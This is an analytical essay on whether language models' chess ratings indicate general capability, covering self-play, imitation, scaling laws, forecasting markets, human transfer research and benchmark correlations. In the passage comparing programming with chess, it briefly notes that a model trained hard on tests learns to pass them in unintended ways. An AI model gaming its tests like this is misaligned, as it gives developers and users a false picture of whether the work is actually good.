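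### Tasks that a computer can check

But many tasks do supply a result from outside the model. An equation may be hard to solve, but anyone can check a solution by substituting it. A computer can run a program and compare its output with the expected output. On tasks like these, a model can keep generating attempts and learning which ones worked, without a human or a stronger model to judge them.

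Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a system on this idea and compared it explicitly with AlphaZero. One language model both sets and solves programming exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs the programs to check that an exercise is valid and that the answer is right. For setting an exercise, the model earns

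reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it. An exercise that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This does the job of AlphaZero's equally strong opponent by keeping the exercises just within the model's reach.

Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of programming and mathematics. The mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although the exercises contained only code. The "zero" in the name means only that the system used no outside exercises; the models had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, including mathematics. A system trained on human material can still become superhuman, as AlphaGo Master did, but that training makes it harder to tell whether the exercises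 gave the models new abilities or brought out abilities they already had.

### From games to other tasks

If practice at games improved a model's general reasoning, it would support the argument from chess more directly. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against themselves, and training made the winning side's moves and reasoning more likely. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The games had taught it habits, such as working through cases one by one, that also appeared in its solutions to mathematics problems.

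Two details of the training resemble AlphaZero's conditions. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, a small version of Gemini, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its general reasoning improved less than that of the model that played itself. Liu and colleagues also had to correct each result for the advantage of moving first or second by subtracting the average result for that role. Without the correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves.

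The gains were much smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model that DeepSeek had already trained in reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. Even at games, a model with ordinary instruction training did almost as well as the self-play model. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Qwen model won an average of 18.7% of its games before self-play and 59.5% after it, while the instruction-trained model won 57.6%. Much of what self-play added may therefore be what a developer's usual training adds anyway.

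More games help somewhat. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had language models invent 26 new games, with automatic checks that the code matched the rules. They first trained four small models to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself. Then they let the small models play themselves. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning tests:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
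|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from imitating the larger model, and self-play added at most 2.8 points. Mistral did better, at 53.7%, after imitating the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems. A wider variety of games did help. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 59.1% after imitation with 4 families of games and 63.5% with 23.

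In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used specialised networks similar to MuZero for the self-play. They turned the networks' search records into written comparisons of moves and trained language models on them. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate at games it hadn't trained on rose from 15% to 45%. As with Queen, AlphaZero's method improved a separate system, and the language model learned from the result.

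All of these experiments support a weak version of step 4, that language models can learn from playing themselves and that some of what they learn carries over to other tasks. None of the models came near superhuman performance, and their training was short. Liu and colleagues used about 51,000 samples of play, while AlphaZero played 44 million chess games. The models were also small, so the results are weak evidence of what a large company could achieve with the same methods and far more computing power.

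### How other fields compare with chess

Whether step 4 holds in a given field depends largely on how many of AlphaZero's advantages the field offers.

| | Chess | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes, in formal proofs | Yes | No |
| Automatic result | Win, draw or loss | Known answer or proof checker | Output or tests | Seldom |
| Practice at the right level | An equal opponent | Problems the model sometimes solves | Exercises the model sometimes solves | Hard to arrange |
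| Cost of an attempt | Tiny | Mostly the model's own reasoning | Low for short programs | Often an experiment |

Mathematics comes closest to chess. A proof checker accepts a correct proof and rejects a faulty one, however strange the argument, so a model can keep learning from it after surpassing its teachers. The main difference is that chess always has the same starting position and goal, whereas in mathematics someone has to choose which theorems to attempt, and a checker can't judge which are worth proving. If the model sets its own problems, its supply of new ideas limits how far it can improve. Pu and colleagues found this limit in programming, even when training was stable.

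Tests can check a small programming exercise about as exactly as the rules of chess decide a game, but they are less reliable for real software. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or not what the customer wanted. Passing the tests is only evidence that a program is good, whereas winning is the whole purpose of a chess game. A model that trains hard enough on the tests will learn to pass them in ways their writers didn't intend.

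Open-ended research lacks most of these advantages. Yu and colleagues point out that feedback is rare and late, that the parts of a project depend on one another, and that the standards for judging a result may become clear only after many experiments. They also surveyed work on language-model self-play and found it concentrated in fields with checkable answers. AI research is a mixed case, because a computer can score a new training method automatically, but a single trial may require training a whole model.

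The obvious substitute is to let a language model judge the work. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone favoured the worse answer. The judges chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time. With written criteria for each task, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. But writing such criteria requires knowing what a good answer contains, and research is often done to find that out.

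## How far is a modest rating from superhuman play?

A player rated 1,800 needs about 1,050 more points to match the best humans. Engineers took decades to improve chess programs by that much, while AlphaZero went from random play to the level of the best humans in under four hours. So the size of the gap is a poor guide to how long a language model would need to close it. What is raising the rating matters more, as does whether it can continue past human level.

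### How long chess programs took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts about 49 years from beginner strength to superhuman play:

| Year | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program, the first to play complete games | about 800 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | just under 3,500 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3,558 |

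The start and end of the 49-year period are both uncertain. The 800 figure comes from a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. Rybka's rating comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs mainly on games against each other. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human in 2006, was rated 2,851 in a different pool of players. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts points out that winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall.

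Taken at face value, the table shows that chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020. Progress didn't slow when programs passed the best humans, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance. At 43 points a year, going from 1,800 to Kasparov's level would take about 24 years.

The programs' progress came from better ideas and faster computers, and AlphaZero needed neither once its training had started.

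### When an imitator can beat its teachers

Language models learn much of their chess by imitation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model that predicts the moves of, for example, 1,500-rated players is limited to their level and when it can play better than they do.

Suppose that k players produce the training games, and that player i chooses move a in position s with probability fᵢ(a|s). A model that learns to predict these games perfectly will learn the average:

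f(a|s) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(a|s)

If the model then picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results. That average can't be higher than the best player's result, so the model can't do better than the best player it learned from.

The limit disappears if the model picks its moves differently. Users can usually set a language model's sampling temperature τ, which works like the temperature in AlphaZero's search. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among four mistakes, at 15% each. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 64% at τ = 0.5, about 93% at τ = 0.25, and always near zero, even if no player in the group is that reliable.

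Sampling at a low temperature in effect takes a vote among the players. This improves play when their mistakes differ, as in the example, or when one player understands endgames and another understands openings. But if the most common move is a mistake, the model will play it. If half of the players fall for the same trap and 40% avoid it, the low-temperature model will fall for it every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks of 50 million parameters, trained on the text of human games from Lichess. One network was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and two others had caps of 1,300 and 1,500. Each network played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

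At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500, while the network capped at 1,500 didn't exceed its cap. The network capped at 1,000 gained around 450 points, which is too many to attribute to chance. That figure is approximate because the caps are ratings from games between humans, while the networks' ratings come from games against an engine.

The improvement was concentrated in a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1,000, low-temperature moves raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points over moves sampled at τ = 1, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 points. A weak player can make sensible moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so removing the blunders raises the player's rating a lot even if the other moves stay the same.

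Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect stopped at 1,500 because stronger players disagree less, which leaves less for a vote to correct. They measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that occurred often, and found less variety as the cap rose. They say, roughly, that a 1,000-rated player may be a noisy version of a 1,500-rated one, but that a 1,500-rated player isn't a noisy version of a 2,000-rated one. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, playing from the list of moves alone, can't get much beyond 1,500 by training on human games. Such a limit would explain why two networks with different caps ended up at about the same rating. Training much larger networks with the same caps would help decide between the two explanations.

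A user of the betting site Manifold ran a smaller test with two networks that Karvonen had released. In a tournament reported under the site's grandmaster market, the network trained on human games scored 20 points out of 28 at temperature 0 and 12.5 at temperature 1. The network trained on Stockfish's games did best at temperature 0.3. The samples are small, but the first result agrees with the theory. The second also makes sense, because voting should help less when the teacher makes few mistakes.

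A model trained on human games can play better than the people it imitates, but this gives little reason to expect superhuman chess from such training. The effect was large for beginners but had disappeared at a rating of 1,500, far below the grandmasters whose errors a model would have to correct to become superhuman. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

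### Learning from a superhuman teacher

In chess, developers don't have to rely on human teachers. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, the first version of their paper on chess networks, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move values for about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years at a twentieth of a second per move.

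They trained a network with 270 million adjustable parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted value. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, above the 2,730 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for the median grandmaster. The network has the same basic design as a language model but can't hold a conversation.

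Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Humans resign lost positions, whereas many programs play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Ratings earned against humans and against programs may also not be comparable, since humans on Lichess seldom play programs. Finally, programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than humans do.

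In won positions, the network gives nearly the same value to every winning move and carries no plan from one move to the next, so it may switch between several ways of winning without completing any of them. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated all five more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes some help from an engine in positions that were already won.

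The teacher, Stockfish with the same short thinking time, was rated 2,713 in a tournament between programs. Networks with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2,007, 2,224 and 2,299. By the Elo formula, the largest would score about 8% against Stockfish. Ratings rose by about 200 points for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a network would need around 100 times as many parameters as the largest one to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues expected that enough size and data would eventually close the gap, but they thought their method "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning Stockfish.

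The same kind of training also works on a network that began as a language model. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained a small Llama model from Meta on the positions that Ruoss and colleagues had collected. The model found Stockfish's best move 0.6% of the time before this training. Afterwards it found the best move 58% of the time and made legal moves 99.9% of the time. Junkin and Nathanson estimated its rating at 2,630 from 1,000 games against each of eleven Stockfish levels.

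That estimate comes from one training run, which took about three weeks on two graphics processors, and it isn't on the scale Lichess uses for humans. Still, a laboratory with far more equipment could probably give a commercial model the same skill. Junkin and Nathanson say that an imitator's skill can't exceed its teacher's. The experiments with voting show exceptions to this rule, but it is approximately true for a teacher as consistent as Stockfish.

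Training on data labeled by a superhuman chess program makes the distance from 1,800 to grandmaster level fairly short, as it did for the Princeton model Queen. This was possible because other people had already built such programs. A language model's progress from 1,800 to 2,700 using Stockfish's labels is therefore a poor guide to fields where no superhuman program exists to label the data.

### How strength grows with computing power

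A series of ratings might be more informative than a single one. The best evidence that strength can follow a predictable trend comes from programs trained with AlphaZero's method on simpler games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, varying network size, training length and board size (from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9).

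At each board size, the best achievable rating followed the same curve. Programs played no better than at random until they had a certain amount of computing power. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power and levelled off at perfect play. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well.

On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two games in three. Jones notes that a simple model gives the same result. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a stronger player is one that has tried more strategies.

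*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports the same logarithmic pattern in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that such a law lets a developer work out before training how large a network to use and what rating to expect from a given budget.

The logarithm also explains why equal gains in Elo need not be equally hard. On the rising part of the curve, the computing power C needed to gain d points is

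C = C₀ × 10^(d/500)

where C₀ is the amount already used. If chess followed the slope that Jones found for Hex, a program that had reached 1,800 with one unit of computing power would face these costs:

| Rating | Total computing power | Added for the last 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 | – |
| 2,300 | 10 | 9 |
| 2,800 | 100 | 90 |
| 3,300 | 1,000 | 900 |

Each step adds the same number of rating points but takes ten times as much effort as the one before. Elo ratings don't measure that effort.

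Rating gains can also come from different sources at different levels. A language model that often forfeits games by making illegal moves can gain hundreds of points by learning to avoid them. After that, it can improve only by choosing better moves, which may be much harder, or much easier if it can learn from a good engine.

The Manifold commenter who predicted a rating of 3,800 assumed a gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, so Jones's slope would make the forecast even higher. But applying such a slope to a general language model is questionable. All of the computing power in Jones's experiments went into Hex, and the programs learned from the results of their own games. A company that spends ten times as much on a language model spends most of that money on things other than chess, and more computing power doesn't remove the limit on what a model can learn by imitating human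 players.

### Does the trend in language models help?

Extrapolating from past rating gains can be misleading, as it would have been for Google's models on ChessBenchLLM. The rating rose from 345 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 to 1,963 for Gemini 3 Pro that November, or more than 300 points a month. At that rate, it would have been near 2,900 by February 2026, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out that month, has a rating of 2,178.

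By November 2026 the leader was Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 2,243 at medium reasoning effort. That is a nine-month gain of 65 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, or 206 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort. The leaderboard converts Carbon's rating to about 2,130 on FIDE's scale, roughly 700 points below the best humans. Closing that gap would take eight years at the slower pace and about two and a half at the faster one. The margin of error on Carbon's rating is as large as either gain, so the plausible range is wider than these two figures.

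Extrapolating a trend works well when the method stays the same and only the amount of compute changes, as in Jones's experiments, but language-model developers keep changing the method. The jump in 2025 came with better reasoning, and the newest models still depend on it heavily. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does badly on chess puzzles when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. If further progress comes from longer or better reasoning, ratings from before 2025 are nearly useless for predicting it.

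More reasoning may substitute for more training. In Hex, Jones found that a program given ten times the training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. Nobody has measured this trade-off for language models at chess. Schultz and colleagues' board-game model gained 221 points when its search grew from 100 to 2,000 simulations. That is about 170 points per tenfold increase in search, well below the 500 points Jones found per tenfold increase in training.

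Puzzle scores may give a steadier trend than game ratings, and Epoch AI can keep the test useful by generating harder puzzles as models improve. But there is no agreed way to convert a puzzle score into a rating. One trader in the Manifold grandmaster market estimated in early 2026 that models would solve nearly all of the current puzzles by late 2027, and guessed that this would put them at the level of a good club player. Claude Opus 4.6, which the trader consulted, gave an estimate of 2,200–2,400, and Grok 4.1 gave 2,400–2,800.

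### What forecasters expect

Traders on Manifold have become less confident that a language model will beat a grandmaster rated 2,700 or more by the end of 2028. They put the chance at 67% in January 2025, 43–48% in early 2026 and 42% in June 2026. A much smaller Manifold market with looser rules stood at 62% in August 2025.

These are probabilities of a specific event, which the main market's rules make both easier and harder than "superhuman chess" suggests. The model needs only one win in a serious game, at any time control. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 is expected to score about 3.6% of the points against one rated 2,700. If all of those points came from wins, the weaker player would have about a 52% chance of winning at least one of 20 games, and draws would lower that chance. A model could therefore settle the market while being much weaker than its opponent.

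The harder part is getting a grandmaster to agree to the game. The model may run many copies of itself to search through moves, but the two sides must communicate in chess notation, described in the market as blind chess. One trader, JohnFaben, objected that grandmasters agree to such games because they expect to win. Magnus Carlsen had played ChatGPT this way, but a grandmaster who expected a close match might refuse to play blindfold. JohnFaben thought that language models could become better than the top grandmasters without ever winning such a game in public. So the probability that a model will be strong enough could be higher than the market's price of 42%.

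The market's creator, MP, called it "my biggest hope for long timelines." When another trader asked what that meant, MP replied that the imminent arrival of superintelligence was unwelcome. MP is therefore treating slow progress at chess as a sign of slow progress in AI generally, a much larger claim than any the traders are betting on.

A second market sets a lower bar and tests it regularly. In Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, the creator, rated about 1,900 by FIDE, plays White against each major new model in a rapid game. The model receives both the moves so far and the current position, and three illegal moves lose. In April 2026, traders gave these chances that some model would win:

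| Models announced before | Chance that one of them wins |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% |
| 2028 | 46% |
| 2029 | 78% |
| 2030 | 79% |

No model had won by then. GPT-5.4 made a mistake in the opening and never recovered. Claude Opus 4.7 played well until it blundered a bishop on move 15. Meta's Muse Spark lost by making three illegal moves, persisting with a capture after the creator had told it the move was illegal. Traders gave the still unreleased Gemini 4 a 27% chance and GPT-6 a 20% chance.

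Those odds are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard. At a FIDE rating of about 2,130, Gemini 4 Carbon should score 79% against a player rated 1,900, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 2,040, should score 69%. The traders may have underestimated the models, or the models may do worse against a person than their ratings against engines suggest, as ChessBenchLLM's operator predicts. A 20-game match between Carbon and a player rated 1,900 would do more to settle this than another leaderboard.

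The two markets' prices also look odd together. Both markets run to the end of 2028, and a model that can beat a 2,700-rated grandmaster can almost certainly beat a player rated 1,900. Dividing June's 42% for the grandmaster by April's 78% for the weaker player implies a chance of about 54% that a model beats a grandmaster by then, if one beats the weaker player. The prices come from different months and different traders, and the grandmaster market allows many attempts. But if the prices can be combined at all, they suggest traders expect language models to gain the 800 points between a strong club player and a top grandmaster quickly once they start beating club players.

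## Does skill at chess go with general ability, in people and in models?

People treated chess as a sign of intelligence long before language models existed. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), whose title refers to the fruit fly that geneticists use as their standard laboratory animal, describes how common this belief was, though it credits the quotation to a later paper by Simon. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had argued more carefully that, because people generally think chess requires thought, a good chess program would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

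In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. A program that could would have "general intelligence", and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* judges that IBM's Deep Blue thoroughly disproved this prediction. Deep Blue played very well, but it couldn't have answered whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. Davis was writing after the 1996 match, in which Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov but lost overall. An improved version won the return match in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½.

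Hofstadter had given up his prediction by 1996, when he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," in a New York Times report that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter had taken the second of Shannon's two options. Simon took the first, saying in the same report that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking.

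They disagreed partly because it was unclear what had made the machine so strong. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two accounts. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited brute calculation at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that the machine's speed had only doubled since 1996. With four or five moves to consider at each turn, doubling the speed lets a search look at most half a turn further ahead. They therefore attributed most of the improvement to better chess knowledge, such as recognising when a bishop is worth more than usual. On either account, the improvement was specific to chess.

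McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the program lacked intelligence because it could only play chess. He rejected the usual reason, that it searched blindly, because any mechanism that produces intelligence, including the brain, will look blind when someone examines its parts.

Deep Blue refuted the claim that only a general intelligence could beat the world champion. It left open the inference people now draw from language models, because that inference concerns systems nobody designed for chess. Hofstadter's prediction was almost the reverse of what happened. Programs that can discuss poetry arrived decades after programs that could beat anyone at chess, and they still play much worse.

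### Chess skill and intelligence in people

Chess skill and general ability might go together even if chess doesn't require general ability. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.25 with short-term memory, 0.24 with processing speed and 0.22 with acquired knowledge, for an average of 0.24.

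Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in chess skill that ability accounts for statistically, about 6%. To put it another way, suppose that both chess skill and ability follow the usual bell curve, and pick two players at random. The better chess player will also have the higher ability with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.24)/π ≈ 0.58

General ability predicted chess skill only slightly better than chance. Numerical ability had a stronger correlation with chess skill, at 0.35. The correlation for visual and spatial ability, which many people think chess depends on, was only 0.13.

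Full IQ tests gave a correlation with chess skill of 0.10, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this figure came from only six results, and one of them, from a group of elite young players, was −0.51. Without that group the correlation rises to 0.24, in line with the others.

The correlation with fluid reasoning also seems weaker among stronger players, at 0.14 for rated players and 0.32 for people without a chess rating. One explanation is that strong players rely on chess knowledge built up over years. Another is that nearly all of them are fairly bright, so their ability varies less, which would weaken the correlation. ACSH's *Chess Success* quotes the researchers as calling strong players "a winnowed distribution of cognitive ability".

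Selecting players of similar strength has the same kind of effect, and we can estimate its size. If r is the correlation in a full population and u is the spread of ratings in the selected group divided by the spread in the full one, the correlation in the group will be

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The ratings in the studies of rated players had an average standard deviation of 148, compared with the 200 that Burgoyne and colleagues take as normal, so u is 0.74. A correlation of 0.32 would then fall to 0.24. That is still above the observed 0.14, but within its 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.25, so selection might explain most of the difference. It's also hard to say whether age, skill or the type of test matters most, because all the adults were rated, most of the children weren't, and the unrated players nearly always took a chess test instead of playing games.

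### Does learning chess improve anything else?

A correlation doesn't show whether chess makes people cleverer or clever people take up chess and do well at it. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to some people and not to others. Psychologists call it transfer when training in one skill improves another. Near transfer is between similar skills, such as driving two makes of car, and far transfer is between skills as different as chess and mathematics.

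Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. They also combined the results of experiments in which schools taught children chess. On average, children who had lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, with gains of 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 would move an average child to about the 63rd percentile, which would be a good result for a few dozen hours of lessons.

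Most of these experiments compared chess lessons with ordinary school. A child who gets a new activity and an enthusiastic instructor may do better for those reasons alone. An active control group deals with this by giving the other children something equally new. Only one of the chess experiments had such a group, so Sala and Gobet looked at similar research on music lessons and on exercises for working memory. These are the gains in standard deviations:

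| Training | Compared with ordinary activities | Compared with another new activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 (nearly all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The memory exercises did improve performance on other memory tasks (near transfer), with an effect size of about 0.45 against either kind of control group. Far transfer mostly disappeared under a fair comparison.

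Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own on chess. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), they tested 233 Italian pupils, mostly eight or nine years old. Some classes had 25 hours of chess lessons, some had 25 hours of checkers and the rest had neither. On a test with six mathematics problems, the chess group solved an average of 1.64, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83, after adjusting for age and earlier scores. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. Pupils in the chess class solved an average of 2.30 problems, compared with 1.63 in the Go class and 2.60 in the class with normal lessons. Each group was a single class, so differences between the teachers or the classes themselves could easily account for those gaps.

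A much larger English trial compared 1,965 children aged nine and ten who were taught chess with 1,900 who were not. A year after the course ended, the groups did equally well in public examinations in mathematics, science and literacy. The trial had no active control group, but that flaw would normally make chess look more beneficial, so it probably doesn't explain why the trial found no benefit.

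Sala and Gobet explain these results with an old theory that skill in one area transfers to another to the extent that the two share elements. The tens of thousands of piece configurations that chess masters know don't help with fractions.

Step 3 of the argument from a chess rating treats chess skill as a sign of general ability, so it needs only a correlation between the two. Training a model on chess to make it more capable would work only if the skill transferred to other tasks. The results on children provide little evidence about whether it would, since small language models trained on games have improved somewhat at mathematics. We also can't assume that the correlation is as weak in models as it is in people, because human chess players have much the same kind of brain, whereas language models released a few years apart can differ enormously in size and training.

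### Do models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others?

Among language models the correlations are far stronger. Epoch AI compared models' results on 15 benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, programming, reasoning and other tasks. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two tests place the models. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

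where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. The median over all pairs of tests was 0.73. For tests of the same type it was 0.79, and for tests of different types it was still 0.68. On the same assumptions as before, a correlation of 0.73 means that the better of two models on one test is also better on the other about 77% of the time, compared with 58% for chess and ability in people.

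Epoch AI warns against reading too much into these figures. Some pairs of tests had only five models in common. A more serious problem is that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. One set of results ran from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 will score higher on any test that isn't far too easy or too hard for both.

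Suppose, for example, that eight models take a chess test and a software test. Models A to D come from an older generation and E to H from a newer one.

| Model | Chess | Software | Chess rank | Software rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 14% | 8 | 7 |
| B | 8% | 22% | 7 | 5 |
| C | 11% | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| D | 14% | 18% | 5 | 6 |
| E | 40% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| F | 45% | 72% | 3 | 1 |
| G | 50% | 60% | 2 | 4 |
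| H | 55% | 68% | 1 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the correlation across all eight models is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. Among the four newer models alone, they add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/60, or zero. It is also zero among the four older models. The model with the higher chess score is better at software in every pair from different generations, but in only half of the pairs from the same generation. Adding a third, still older generation with the same pattern would raise the overall correlation to 0.90, but chess scores would still not help in choosing among the newest models.

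The same effect weakens correlations among strong human players. A rising chess score is some evidence that language models in general have become more capable. But comparing this month's leading models requires the correlation among those models, which could be much lower than 0.73.

The correlation also depends on leaving out specialists. If we add Stockfish to the table, with 100% on chess and 0% on software, the correlation across the nine systems drops from 0.76 to 0.23. Queen, the Princeton chess model, would have a similar effect if it took both tests. So using a chess score as evidence of breadth again depends on step 2.

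### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because the tests agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles test is one of the inputs. In *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI lists 59 tests and says that 264 models have an index score. The index excludes ratings from games because its method needs scores between 0% and 100%.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index borrows a technique that schools use to compare students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a test is

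P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the models' scores, and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150.

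The Elo formula gives the same curve, with C as the player's rating, D as the opponent's rating and α equal to ln 10/400, or about 0.00576. Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a player's rating and a test's difficulty to the rating that chess sites give a puzzle. The main difference is that Elo uses the same slope, α, for every opponent, while each test in the index has its own.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI of visual pattern puzzles.

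| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula can also run backwards, from a score on one test to an estimate of general capability:

C = D + ln(P / (1 − P)) / α

This is roughly what someone does when inferring general ability from chess, but real scores scatter around the curve. Before fitting the data, Epoch AI assumes that on a typical test this scatter is about 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%. Scoring 60% instead of 50% raises the estimate of C by 5 points on a test with WeirdML's slope, and by 2 points on one with ARC-AGI's. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete, as measured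 by the evaluation group METR. So if Chess Puzzles has a shallow slope, an ordinary amount of scatter could make a model seem able to complete tasks twice as long as it actually can. Using dozens of tests averages out much of this scatter, which isn't possible with a single chess score.

Scores on most of the tests correlate strongly with the index, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96. Some correlation is inevitable because each test helps determine the index. Epoch AI's summary doesn't discuss Chess Puzzles separately.

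A LessWrong post, *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, groups 27 tests by how similarly they rate the same models. Three grouping methods all put Chess Puzzles with tests of practical work, such as fixing software, building websites and doing office tasks. The post jokes that "chess puzzles are AGI" and suggests that all these tasks need reasoning over several steps.

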